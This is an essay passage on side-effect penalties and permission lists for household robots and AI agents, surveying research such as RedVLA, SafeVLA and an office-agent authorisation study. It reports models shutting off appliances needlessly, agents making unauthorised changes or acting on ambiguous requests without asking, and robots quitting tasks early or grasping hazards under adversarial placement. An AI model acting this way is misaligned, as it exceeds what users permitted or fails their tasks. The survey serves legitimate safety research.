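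Robots also shouldn't be made too eager to help. ElMallah and colleagues tested six AI models in their simulated house, and the best scored 61.9%. More than twice as many failures involved a wrongful intervention as involved a missed one. Three of the models switched off the stove or the water main before looking through any camera, even when the alarm was faulty or the cause was harmless. Residents will not keep a robot for long if it interrupts their cooking whenever the smoke alarm misfires.

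The list restricts contact but not speech, so the robot can often help without touching anything. It could tell the resident about the pot, and the designer could reward it for doing so. A needless warning is usually less of a nuisance than a needless shutdown. But a warning is not enough if nobody answers within 170 seconds.

The reply is weaker when the robot itself caused the danger. Suppose the robot heated soup on the previous errand and left the hob on. The knob was on the list for that errand but isn't on the list for fetching the mug, so the robot would be penalised for turning the hob off. If it knocks over the vase and water runs towards a socket, picking up the vase and fetching a cloth both add to the penalty. The designer could fix this by permitting any contact that stops or repairs something the robot started, but the robot would then need to keep track of what it had started.

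### When a floor becomes many tiles

Every list depends on how the robot divides a room into objects. Turner gave the example of an agent that is penalized for breaking up a tile floor because "floor → tiles" is not on its list. If the agent later represents the floor as separate tiles, each tile it removes is still a tile, so it can pull up the whole floor without penalty.

The contact penalty has the same weakness in a simpler form. If the robot's vision groups the shelf and the spice jars on it into one object called "shelf", the robot may sweep the jars aside without penalty. If it splits the mug into a cup and a handle, and only "cup" is on the list, the robot is penalized for holding the mug by its handle. Grouping also changes the size of the penalty. For touching every bowl in a stack of six, the penalty is 6λ if the robot sees six bowls and λ if it sees one stack. In their crowded-table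 tests, Ling and colleagues treated a stack of bowls as a single object, which is sensible for planning a path, but the penalty for breaking all six bowls would then be the same as for breaking one.

These divisions can change without anyone editing the list. A software update may bring a new vision model, or the robot may see a cabinet as one object from the doorway and as forty up close. Turner at first expected that the same state of the world ought to get the same score under any new division. He later thought this would be tricky to prove, even if the designer knew exactly how the old objects corresponded to the new ones.

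Training in simulation avoids much of the problem, because the division of the scene into objects comes from the simulator rather than the robot's vision, and the designer can keep it fixed. For a robot that learns in a real home, the designer could at least replay old recordings after each update and check whether the penalties have changed.

### Several lists with different degrees of permission

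A reader of *Worrying about the Vase* suggested using more than one list. Some objects would be off limits. Others could be moved as long as they stayed usable, so the robot could pick up a book but not leave it out of reach or take it while someone was reading. The robot would have full permission to change the rest. In the kitchen, the vase and the cat would be off limits, and the robot would have full permission for the floor and table. It could move the mug and the cereal box as long as it kept both intact and the box upright.

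The reader recognised that this approach is difficult because someone must write down or learn what "working" means for almost every kind of object. Turner replied that it replaces the simple aim of avoiding unknown effects on unknown objects with the much larger aim of learning what to do with each object. He also thought that a solution with more parts is less likely to work. The reader answered that a solution that is too simple can also fail.

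Robot engineers have built systems much like this one. *Manipulation Planning Among Movable Obstacles Using Physics-Based Adaptive Motion Primitives* (Saxena, Saleem and Likhachev, 2021) gives each object its own limits on contact, tilting, toppling and speed. A robot might handle a box of sugar freely but have to keep a cup of coffee level, and it could not touch an immovable obstacle. *Planning for Manipulation among Movable Objects* (2023) does not let a movable object tilt beyond 25 degrees, move faster than one metre per second or fall off the shelf. One set of physical limits like these covers many objects without defining what each is for, which avoids much of the work that worried Turner. But it would not keep the robot from taking a book that someone was reading.

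Permission can also be a matter of degree. Ling and colleagues had a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, rate how poorly each object would tolerate contact on a scale from 0 to 10. A toy bear scored 3 and a wine glass 8. The planner could push objects rated 5 or lower, but it also checked what they were likely to hit when pushed. *Direct Contact-Tolerant Motion Planning With Vision Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to a car-like robot that drives through clutter and can brush against movable or soft objects.

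A contact penalty could use such ratings to penalize touching the wine glass more than touching the bear. The original permitted list is the special case in which the penalty for each object is either zero or λ. The ratings would not solve the cereal-box problem, however, because a single hard blow would still be penalized less than five steps of careful handling. To solve that problem, the designer also needs limits on tilt and speed.

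A robot can break even good limits if it wrongly predicts the result of a push. Saxena and colleagues ran 39 plans on a real robot after checking in simulation that each stayed within the limits. Seven broke the limits anyway, mainly because the simulator had the friction wrong or the robot had misjudged where the objects were.

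## Getting the list from instructions, questions and the room itself

Writing the five entries for the mug errand takes a minute or two. But a manufacturer with robots in 10,000 homes, each doing 50 kinds of errand, would need half a million such lists, and some would become wrong as soon as residents bought new things. Engineers can't write them all in advance, so the robot will have to work out most of its list in the home. It could ask the resident, look at how people have arranged the room, learn from complaints, or guess from the instruction.

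### Asking about a few things

People would soon stop using a robot that asked about all two hundred objects in the kitchen. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) therefore studies an agent that may interrupt its user only once, to ask about a few things. The agent sorts the features of its surroundings, such as the position of a box or whether a door is open, into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It leaves the features it is unsure about alone until the user gives permission.

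The agent asks only about changes that could help. If the best route to the table never involves moving the toaster, whatever the resident's other answers, there is no point in asking about the toaster. The agent chooses among the remaining features by regret, which is the reward it could miss by asking one question when another would have been better. Let u(Q, C) be the reward for the agent's best safe plan if it asks about the features in Q and the user would allow changes to the features in C. Then:

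> worst-case regret of Q = the largest value of u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)

where Q′ can be any question about the same number of features, and C any set of features that the user might allow. The agent asks the question with the smallest worst-case regret.

Suppose the kitchen robot may ask about two things before it carries the mug to the table. It knows four routes, and each step costs one point:

| Route | Permission it needs | Steps |
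|---|---|---|
| Long way | none | 40 |
| Through the utility room | open the door | 35 |
| Short passage | move the vase | 34 |
| Short passage, then over a rug | move the vase and cross the rug | 31 |

With three unknown features, there are three possible questions about two of them:

| The robot asks about | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| vase and rug | the resident would allow only the door | 40 − 35 = 5 |
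| vase and door | the resident would allow the vase and the rug | 34 − 31 = 3 |
| rug and door | the resident would allow the vase and the rug, but not the door | 40 − 31 = 9 |

The robot should ask about the vase and the door. A robot that planned only for the fastest route would ask about the vase and the rug, because that route needs both. But if the resident refused to let it move the vase, permission to cross the rug would be useless, and the robot would have to go the long way.

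Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested the method in 1,500 small grid worlds, each with ten carpets that the user might want kept clean. The method always found a question with the smallest worst-case regret. A greedy method did about as well when the agent could ask about only one or two carpets, but it did worse with longer questions. Worst-case regret doesn't account for how likely each answer is. When the researchers gave the agent a probability that the user would say yes, their method did better than the greedy one except when that probability was very high or very low.

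A badly chosen question only wastes the agent's time, because the agent still leaves alone everything it has no permission to change. Since such changes are banned rather than penalized, the agent can't trade damage for reward, but it may have no permitted way to do its task. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same researchers tried to minimize the number of features the agent must ask about before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

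When a robot asks for permission, the typical error is that the resident answers a slightly different question. For example, the robot asks whether it may open the utility-room door, and the resident says yes, assuming the robot will shut it again. The robot leaves it open and the cat gets out. Zhang, Durfee and Singh discussed an extension in which the agent can ask whether it may open a door provided it closes it by the end. To ask this, the robot would still need to know that an open door matters. Their agent had a complete model of what each action would change, which a robot in a real kitchen won't have.

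### Reading the room

The robot can infer the answers to some of these questions from how the resident has kept the kitchen. If people walk down the short passage every day and the vase is still whole, they have probably been walking round it on purpose. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019).

The robot starts with a guess about what the resident cares about, such as unbroken vases or clean carpets. It then works out what someone with those preferences might have done in the room over some period before it arrived. The imagined resident usually picks the better action, but acts almost at random when the choice makes little difference. The robot adds up the probability of every past that ends with the room as it is now:

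> p(room now | preferences) = sum of p(past | preferences) over every past that ends in this room

It then adjusts its guess about the preferences to make this probability as large as possible.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why the passage matters. Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase breaks it on 5% of trips, and a person who does care breaks it on 0.1%. After 100 trips, the probability that the vase is still whole is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, if the residents don't care about it, and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, if they do. An unbroken vase is therefore about 150 times more likely if they care. After only three trips, the probabilities are 86% and almost 100%, so an unbroken vase is hardly any evidence that they care.

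Only some features of a room are evidence of what people want. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a dusty vase. Keeping a vase whole takes effort, but a vase gathers dust whatever its owner prefers, so the robot shouldn't conclude that the owner likes dust.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. In one, the robot earned reward only for reaching a door, but it inferred that it should not break the vase on the way and went around it. In another, a toy train needed fresh batteries to keep running. One of the two batteries was already gone and the train was running, so the robot inferred that it could use the other battery to keep it running. Agents with a general penalty on change treated using the battery as a side effect, and let the train stop when their task reward didn't include keeping it running.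 A robot that infers preferences from the state of a room can therefore learn which changes are allowed as well as which to avoid.

The method typically fails with things that nobody has had a chance to damage. In one test, the vase stood on the robot's route but far from any route the resident would have taken. It would have been intact whether or not the resident cared about it, so the robot learned almost nothing from it and broke it. Agents with a penalty on change went around it. The algorithm also avoided the vase when it was not given the resident's starting point, because some of the resident's possible routes then went past the vase. But that wouldn't help with an heirloom in a guest room that nobody enters, or with a vase that arrived this morning.

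A room can also mislead the robot about what people want. If the resident's bedroom is a mess, the algorithm won't infer a preference for tidiness, even though the resident may have bought the robot to tidy up. Shah and colleagues added the inferred preferences to the task reward, with a weight to balance the two. But they suggested that the robot could tell the resident about conflicts and ask for more information. The robot may also take on jobs that nobody gave it. In one test, it saw apples in a basket near some trees and started picking more. The researchers intended that result, but were not sure it would be desirable in general.

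It is unclear how well any of this would work in a real kitchen. The original algorithm needed a model of how the world works and a hand-written set of relevant features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced the exhaustive search through possible pasts with a learned model that runs backwards from the present. In a physics simulator, this method learned to perform several tasks fairly well from a small number of observed states. But those states came from a policy trained on the task, whereas the state of a kitchen results from several people doing many things. The paper also concluded that information from observed states can't completely replace a reward from the designer.

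A more basic problem with using this method to write a permitted list is that it protects an object only when it finds evidence that people care about it, whereas a permitted list puts everything off limits until someone allows it. It would probably be safer to keep the contact penalty for every unlisted object and use evidence from the room to decide which objects deserve a larger one. The vase in the passage would then get a larger penalty, and the heirloom in the guest room would keep the ordinary one.

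### Learning from complaints

If the resident sees the robot push a dirty box across the rug, they will probably object, and the robot can learn from the objection. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) studies agents that start with no knowledge of their side effects. The agent collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty for each action in each situation, and replans with those predictions. Because the model generalises, the robot can learn from one complaint about a rug to avoid dirtying the other rugs too.

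The agent puts its task first and reduces side effects only as far as its slack allows, rather than subtracting these penalties from its task reward. Slack is the amount of task reward the agent may give up. The smallest slack that avoids all side effects is the difference in task reward between the best plan overall and the best plan that never uses a harmful action. In the original kitchen example, the short passage was worth 0.71 more than the long way, so the slack would have to be at least 0.71. A resident may find slack easier to set than a penalty weight, because it means deciding how much slower the errand may be. Someone might accept a little dirt on the rug if avoiding it took the robot ten times as long.

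Feedback can take several forms, and each can mislead the agent:

| What the person does | What the agent can get wrong |
|---|---|
| Gives an exact penalty for an action chosen at random | the penalty itself, because people find exact numbers hard to give |
| Approves or rejects an action chosen at random | how bad a rejected action is |
| Watches the robot and corrects it | other acceptable actions, because it treats everything except the correction as wrong |
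| Demonstrates the task | situations that the demonstration did not include |

In tests, a simulated box-pushing robot needed the fewest examples when it learned from corrections. Demonstrations did not always reduce the side effects, even when the person gave more demonstrations. But if a resident has to watch every errand to correct the robot, it saves them little effort.

Complaints usually come after the damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues limited their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, which suits a dirty rug better than a broken vase and should exclude anything that could hurt the cat. The agent could practise in a simulator instead, but then the designer would have to specify the penalties there, which feedback was meant to avoid.

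The robot must also perceive what the person is objecting to. When the researchers prevented the box-pushing agent from observing the floor surface, it learned less well. The person would object to pushing the box in one place but not in another, and the agent couldn't tell that the rug was the difference. The method also links each penalty to a single action with an immediate effect, so it would have trouble with the overflowing sink.

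Sometimes the room is the easiest thing to change. Saisubramanian and colleagues also let a person make small changes to the surroundings, such as removing the rug, as long as the robot could still do its task. They cited a study that found people are generally willing to do this. In the kitchen, the resident could move the vase out of the passage.

### Guessing from the instruction

A vision-language-action model has no explicit permitted list. It receives camera images and an instruction such as "bring me the blue mug", and produces movements. Anything it has learned about which objects the task needs is inside the network, where nobody can read it as a list. The only practical way to test whether the model has inferred the right objects is to observe the robot's behaviour.

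In April 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *RedVLA*. They started with simulated tabletop tasks that the models could usually do and recorded the gripper's path. They then added one hazardous or vulnerable object where the gripper was likely to meet it, without changing the instruction or making the task impossible. If the robot did no damage, a search program moved the object a little closer to the gripper's path and reran the task, up to ten times.

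With this procedure, the average rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA, the weakest of the six models, to 95.5% for π0.5. In most of the unsafe runs, the robot was completing its task or at least handling the right objects, rather than flailing aimlessly. In some scenes, though, the models went for the added object and almost never finished the task. So a model can get even the first entry on the list wrong, although the instruction names it.

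The result also held on real robot arms, which had succeeded at the original tasks more than 90% of the time. When the team put a knife on the target object or stood cups along the arm's path, the robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials.

These figures show that the models don't reliably avoid objects outside the task, but they don't estimate how often a robot would do damage in a home, because someone had placed an object in the robot's way in every scene. Before the search program adjusted the placement, a single run was unsafe 38.7% to 57.0% of the time, depending on the model. When the team reran each adjusted scene once on the model it had been adjusted for, the range was 45.9% to 70.5%. The 95.5% therefore seems to measure how reliably the search can find a bad placement, rather than how often a given placement leads to damage. Placing the object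 at random also caused less unsafe behaviour than placing it near the gripper's path.

In the tests, models that were better at ordinary tasks also did more damage. An improved version of OpenVLA succeeded in 97.1% of the original scenes, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA, but its rate of unsafe behaviour was also higher, at 90.5% compared with 64.9%. The researchers suggested that following instructions better may make a model more likely to behave unsafely. A simpler explanation is that a competent arm takes a more predictable path, which makes it easier to put something in the way. If so, the trend shouldn't worry a household where nobody is deliberately putting objects in the robot's way.

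Still, people do leave vases in passages and knives on worktops. Even a low rate of damage would add up, because a home robot repeats its errands often. If one errand in a thousand ended in a breakage, a robot running 20 errands a day would break something about every 50 days.

*Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, October 2026) examines what happens inside such models when danger appears. Vo and Phung gave three models the instruction "complete the household task" with frames from 1,506 videos in which a household robot causes harm, for example by dropping a mug or starting a kitchen fire. They measured how unusual the changes in each model's internal activity were as the harm appeared, compared with the calm parts of the videos. They also recorded whether the model's first movement would take the gripper towards the danger.

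The internal activity changed most in the parts of the network that process images and language, and less in the part that produces movements. But much of the change had little to do with danger, since accounting for movement and altered appearance in the video reduced the difference to about a third. The first movement was mostly towards the danger for all three models on the larger set of videos and for two of them on the smaller set.

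This is weaker evidence about household damage than it may look. Vo and Phung did not compare the movements with movements in calm frames, so the arms might have moved towards the same spot even if nothing had gone wrong there. Moving towards danger isn't always a mistake either, since a robot has to approach a stove to turn it off. The models saw single frames with a vague instruction, and no real robot moved. The study does suggest that a network can contain information about a hazard without it affecting the arm much, which would be a good reason to check the movements separately.

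*RedVLA* describes such a check, a monitor that reads the internal activity of one of the models and stops the robot when the estimated risk gets too high. On tasks like those in its training, the monitor reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 90.9% to 31.4%, while ordinary task success fell by about 4 percentage points. On unfamiliar tasks, the unsafe rate fell from 98.3% to 46.7%, and task success fell by 10 points. This is a large improvement, but the monitor was trained on examples of damage, so it doesn't give the robot a list of what the task needs. Designers could instead have a language model write the list from the instruction and a picture of the room, and could then at least read it before the robot moved.

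### Unauthorised changes in office software

Software agents that handle email and calendars face a similar problem, and their mistakes are easier to count because a computer can log every change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), an October 2026 paper, tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks. Each task came with an authorisation boundary, which is the set of changes that the user's request permits. The test counted a change as unauthorised if it was outside that set:

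> unauthorised changes = changes made − (changes the request permits + minor bookkeeping)

For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, the agent may cancel that meeting but not the series. If a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, the agent may not also comment on the internal ticket about it, even if that might seem helpful.

Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Most of the 12.8% came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "the Q3 Plan email" when there were two. The correct response was to ask which one, so the boundary permitted no changes. The test set no goal for these requests, so it counted all of these runs as meeting the goal. Without the ambiguous requests, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change. That is probably the better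 estimate of how often an agent does its job but also makes a change it wasn't authorised to make.

Like a permitted list, an authorisation boundary depends on the task and forbids everything it doesn't include. But it is more precise, because it specifies the action and the part of the record that may change, as well as the object. Software agents can also read a record without changing it, whereas a robot may have to move the cereal box to see what is behind it. The researchers used the boundary only to score agents after they had acted, not to train them.

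Even in office software, people don't fully agree on where the boundary lies. Three people who had not written the paper checked a sample of changes. They reached no clear majority on some, and on the 78 where they did, the majority agreed with the test on 72. They also thought only 10 of 13 supposedly ambiguous requests needed a question. The paper therefore treats an unauthorised change as a breach of the stated rules, without claiming that it did harm. People in a household would probably disagree more, since one resident may not mind the robot moving a book that another left open on purpose.

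The agents had instructions to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of such cases. In a smaller test with three models, a stricter policy of confirming before acting reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the share of goals the agents met by 13 to 17 percentage points. Choosing questions by regret, as Zhang, Durfee and Singh did, might recover some of that loss, because the agent would ask only when the answer could change its plan.

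## How heavy the penalty should be, and what training does with it

The permitted list will sometimes omit something the errand needs, whether it comes from an engineer, the resident or a language model. The penalty weight, λ, then largely determines what the robot does. The case for the design relied on there being a value of λ that makes the robot avoid everything off the list and still do its task. Any value above about 0.82 was enough in the first kitchen calculation, which used a complete list. If one needed entry is missing, there may be no such value.

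### An errand that no single weight gets right

Suppose the designer forgot to list the cereal box, which the robot has to move on either route. The robot gets 10 points for delivering the mug and loses 0.1 points per second, a penalty that replaces discounting and makes the sums easier. It also loses λ points for each unlisted object it touches during the errand, however long the touch lasts. The short passage takes 20 seconds, with a 50% chance of touching the vase. The way round takes 60 seconds and avoids the vase. The robot can also turn down the errand at once, for a score of 0.

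If the robot takes the passage, it loses 2 for time, λ for the box and an average of 0.5λ for the vase, so its score is 8 − 1.5λ. If it goes round, it loses 6 for time and λ for the box, so its score is 4 − λ.

| λ | Short passage | Way round | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 10 | −7 | −6 | 0 |

The robot does best by taking the passage and risking the vase when λ is below about 5.3, and by doing nothing when λ is higher. The careful route around beats the passage only when λ is above 8, and by then both score less than doing nothing, so no value of λ leads the robot to go around.

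The trouble is that λ has to be both high and low. Going round takes 40 seconds longer, which costs 4, and saves half a touch on average, so λ must be above 8 to make the detour worthwhile. But the robot also pays λ for the box, and the careful errand is worth only 4 before that payment, so λ must be below 4. In general, the careful route wins only if:

> extra cost of the careful route ÷ touches it avoids < λ < value of the careful errand ÷ touches it can't avoid

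Here the left side is 8 and the right side is 4. A designer who tuned λ by trial and error would see a reckless robot at λ = 5 and an idle one at λ = 6, and might spend a long time trying values in between, even though the mistake was in the list.

### Repairing the reward

The simplest repair is to list the box. The scores are then 8 − 0.5λ for the passage, 4 for the way round and 0 for doing nothing, so the robot goes round whenever λ is above 8. λ has no upper limit, because the way round no longer incurs a penalty.

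The designer could also weight each object by its fragility, as suggested earlier, with 20 for the vase and 1 for the box, for example. The passage then scores 8 − 1 − 10 = −3 and the way round scores 4 − 1 = 3. Gaps in the list matter less under this scheme, because leaving out a sturdy object lowers the robot's score only slightly. But an object the robot doesn't recognise should probably get a high weight, so the original problem would return whenever the errand depended on one.

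Raising the reward for delivery also works, but it can lead the robot to risk the vase when the way round is blocked. If delivery earns 20, the way round is best for any λ between 8 and 14. But if λ is 10 and someone has blocked the way round, the passage still scores 18 − 15 = 3, so the robot takes it instead of giving up. With separate weights and the original reward, the robot would turn down the errand. Listing the box has the same drawback as raising the reward unless λ is above 16.

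Each second carries a penalty of 0.1, so any weight can be converted into time. With a weight of 20, the robot will take up to 200 extra seconds to avoid one certain touch. Unlikely touches deter it much less. If the chance of touching the vase were 5%, a weight of 20 would produce an average penalty of 1 per trip through the passage, while the detour adds a penalty of 4. The robot would take the passage every time and touch the vase about once in 20 errands. The weight would have to be above 80 for the robot to take the detour instead.

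### A penalty for moving anything except the target

Even when the careful route has the highest score, a robot may not learn to take it. The nearest thing to a test of the contact penalty is the work of Ni and colleagues from 2021, revised in 2022. Their penalty for moving anything except the target amounts to a permitted list with a single entry. Their reward at each step was:

> reward = task reward + λ × (disturbance one step earlier − disturbance now)

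Disturbance is the sum of the other objects' distances, in metres, from where they started. The robot loses reward when the disturbance grows and gains reward when it shrinks. Ni and colleagues chose this measure over contact partly because it is easier to calculate, and partly because their robot relied on a camera, which can show an object moving but not the force on it.

Without discounting, most of the terms cancel when the rewards are added up. Over three steps, with d₀ as the disturbance at the start, the sum is:

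> (d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + (d₂ − d₃) = d₀ − d₃

Since d₀ is zero, the total penalty without discounting is λ times the final disturbance, so putting the cereal box back cancels the penalty for moving it. With discounting, putting it back cancels only part of the penalty. Ni and colleagues used a λ of 15 and a γ of 0.99, so pushing the box 30 cm would incur a penalty of 4.5. Returning it 50 steps later would cancel about 2.7 of that, discounted to the time of the push.

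The robot trained in simulated kitchens, where it had 200 steps to find an object, pick it up with a magnet and carry it to a given spot. Ni and colleagues then tested it in five new kitchens with objects it had never handled. They counted a delivery as undisturbed if the final disturbance was less than about 1 cm. The table gives averages over five training runs of 45 million steps each:

| Training | Deliveries | Undisturbed deliveries |
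|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Penalty added after 20 million steps | 80.1% | 46.5% |

Most of the robots trained with the penalty from the start hardly learned to deliver. Ni and colleagues ran this training 20 times, including variants in which the robot also learned a side task, such as predicting whether its next action would move something. In 16 of the 20 runs, the robot delivered the object less than 10% of the time. It had usually learned to pick the object up, which earned a bonus, and then to end the episode within about seven steps, as if a kitchen robot lifted the mug off the shelf and then declared the errand finished.

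This inaction has a different cause from the inaction in the kitchen calculation, where doing nothing was the best choice at high values of λ. Here, a much better policy almost certainly existed, because robots given the same penalty later in training delivered 80% of the time. The robots that became inactive when given the penalty early were stuck at a local optimum, where every small change in behaviour lowers the score even though a very different policy would raise it. Changing λ or the list is the remedy when inaction is the best choice, whereas the remedy for a local optimum is to change the training.

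### Why beginners give up

Ni and colleagues suggested that an early penalty discourages the robot from exploring before it has learned the task. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 10, the cereal box is on the list and time carries no penalty. A beginner that delivers one mug in 20 attempts averages 0.5 per attempt from deliveries, but if it also bumps into two unlisted objects each time, it loses 20 per attempt. Stopping scores 0, so the beginner learns to stop long before it learns to deliver, and then it gets no more practice.

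A robot that already delivers four mugs in five earns 8 per attempt on average. If it bumps into one object every second trip, it loses an average of 5 per attempt, which leaves 3. It can raise its score by bumping into fewer things, whereas giving up would lower it, so it helps to train the robot without the penalty first.

The staged training worked well by the standards of the time, but about 42% of the robot's deliveries still left something out of place. The result also varied between kitchens, and in the five that Ni and colleagues used for tuning, the undisturbed rate was only 29.7%. In the test kitchens, about 80% of runs would have counted as successful if the objects could end up a total of one metre from where they started, so much of the remaining disturbance was small. Whether that matters depends on how close the objects were to the edge of the counter.

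The penalty seems to have made the robots more careful regardless of when it was introduced. About 58% of deliveries were undisturbed whether the penalty applied from the start or came later, compared with 43% without it. Applying it from the start mainly reduced the number of deliveries. Few of those robots delivered anything, so their 58% is a rough figure.

In about 5% of test runs, the staged robots moved an object out of the way and later put it back, which the formula allows. Ni and colleagues had also added actions such as tilting the camera, because the robot often couldn't see what it was about to hit. The trained robots learned to use these actions and almost always began by looking down.

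In the tuning kitchens, adding the penalty in the second stage even raised the overall success rate slightly, probably because collisions waste time. One robot trained without the penalty was sent for a mug and spent so many steps pushing against chairs and a bowl that it ran out of time.

### A robot hand that would not touch anything

Two years earlier, Huang and colleagues had run into the same problem with a robot hand. They penalised sudden increases in force, since 20 newtons is more likely to do damage if it arrives in a fraction of a second than if it builds up gradually. For each fingertip, the impact is the increase in force since the previous step, or zero if the force has not increased. The penalty is then:

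> penalty = impact ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × (impact − 2)))

The penalty is about 0.12 for an impact of 1 newton and almost 5 for an impact of 5 newtons. Pressing with 5 newtons all at once therefore incurs about eight times the penalty of building up to it in five equal steps, which totals about 0.6.

A simulated hand had to press a block with more than 5 newtons to earn a reward of 1. Without the penalty, it learned to do this quickly but roughly. With the penalty, it learned to avoid touching anything and never completed the task. By the formula, a gradual press would have scored about 0.4, compared with zero for doing nothing. As in the simulated kitchens, the robot incurred the penalty before it had found the reward.

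Penalising only actual damage did not help either. In a harder version of the task, the block broke if any impact exceeded 3 newtons. Breaking it carried a penalty of 0.5, and a successful press earned a reward of 5. A hand with no other penalty broke the block a few times and then stopped touching it, so it could not learn that a gentler touch would have been fine.

Huang and colleagues solved the problem by rewarding curiosity. They trained five small neural networks to predict the penalty for each action, and gave the hand a bonus when the actual penalty was surprising. The bonus shrank as the impact grew, so the hand gained most from light touches whose penalties the networks could not yet predict. The hand then learned to press both the fragile block and the ordinary one, and it pressed the ordinary one as quickly as a hand trained without the penalty, but much more gently.

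A more general bonus, for any surprising movement or sensation, did not work. The hand tried unusual poses but seldom touched the block. On a physical hand, the version with a bonus for surprising penalties learned the fragile task most consistently, but each version had only three runs, and pressing a foam block is far simpler than fetching a mug.

Of the two remedies, staged training is acceptable only in simulation, because the robot can break things freely for the first 20 million steps. Curiosity about light touches is better suited to a robot that has to learn on real objects, but in the kitchen it would also give the robot a reason to tap the vase.

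### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Instead of choosing λ, the designer could choose how much contact to allow. Engineers call this a constrained Markov decision process. The robot has to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping its average contact at or below a limit, b. A common way to train it is to adjust λ automatically after each round of practice:

> new λ = old λ + α × (average contact − b)

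If the result is negative, λ is set to zero. The number α controls how fast λ changes. λ rises when the robot exceeds the limit, which increases the penalty for contact, and falls when the robot stays under it. A weight that adapts in this way is called a Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose the cereal box is listed and the limit is 0.1 unlisted touches per errand. The robot starts with λ at zero and takes the passage, where it averages 0.5 unlisted touches. This is over the limit, so λ rises, and once it passes 8 the robot switches to the long way. It now touches nothing unlisted, so λ falls until the robot prefers the passage again. These swings can continue for some time and are a known weakness of the method.

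The limit also applies only to the average. The robot's best policy is to take the passage on every fifth errand, which uses up its allowance exactly and scores an average of 4.8, compared with 4 for always going round. It would still touch the vase about once in ten errands.

An adaptive weight also doesn't make up for a missing entry on the list. If the box is unlisted, the designer might allow one touch per errand so that the robot can move it. But the robot then does best by taking the passage on two errands out of three and refusing the third, which averages one touch per errand and scores 5.33. Going round every time also averages one touch but scores only 4.

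Huang and colleagues also objected to limits because the designer must know in advance how much force the task requires. They preferred to add the rewards and penalties together. The designer can then give a larger reward to a task that is important enough to justify some rough handling.

Ni and colleagues compared their staged training with a constrained method, which did poorly. When λ started at 1, the robot delivered 30.8% of the time, and 15.2% of its runs were deliveries without disturbance. When λ started at 15, it never delivered. This was a harsh test, however, because the limit on total disturbance was zero. The total can't be negative, so λ could rise during training but never fall. Robots trained with the constrained method also had no practice period without a penalty.

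### Constrained training since 2025

Constrained training looks much more promising with newer robot models. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had already learned household tasks by imitating examples in simulated homes. They then trained it to avoid five kinds of dangerous event, such as getting stuck in a corner, hitting an object it had seen earlier, and knocking over fragile things near its target. Each event counted as one violation, and they set the limit at 20% of the violations made by a similar robot with no safety training.

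| Training | Finding an object: success, violations | Picking it up: success, violations | Finding and fetching: success, violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| Fixed penalty | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| Adaptive weight | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

With the adaptive weight, the robot averaged far fewer violations per run on all three tasks, and its success rate was slightly higher. With the fixed penalty, it averaged fewer violations on two tasks but became noticeably worse at both. Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed weights, and none that met the limit matched the adaptive version's success rate.

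Three factors may explain why the method did so much better here than in the earlier kitchen tests. The robot was already competent, the limit was above zero, and λ started at 0.001, so the penalty was almost absent at first. In effect, this is staged training with a gradual second stage. No experiment has separated these factors, but the earlier results suggest that starting with a competent robot matters a lot.

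When the task was impossible, the trained robot usually explored for a while and then stopped, averaging 2.2 violations. The robot without safety training kept colliding with things and averaged 71.7. Giving up is the right response to an impossible task, so a designer shouldn't try to eliminate inaction altogether.

Still, the robot averaged eight violations per fetching task, which the limit allowed. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) tested the same method but counted a run as successful only if the robot reached the goal without any violations. By that standard, the robot succeeded in 59% of searches and 34% of fetching tasks. The average number of violations was close to the original figures, so the lower success rates probably come mainly from the stricter definition of success.

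Tayal and Nambi proposed a way to avoid trading safety against speed at every step. During training, a separate network estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation from where it is. If it can, with enough margin, the robot learns only from the task reward. Otherwise, it learns only how to get back to safety. The robot would learn to move quickly across a clear kitchen floor and to move away when it is beside the vase.

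This gating raised violation-free success on the fetching task from 34% to 49%. Across five simulated settings, it reduced violations by an average of 57% compared with Zhang and colleagues' method. In one setting, Tayal and Nambi replaced the gating with an ordinary penalty based on the same safety estimates, and success fell from 54% to 33%, so the gating itself seems to matter. But gating wouldn't solve the problem of the unlisted cereal box. If touching the box counts as a violation, the robot can't reach the mug without committing one, and it would mostly learn to stay away from the shelf.

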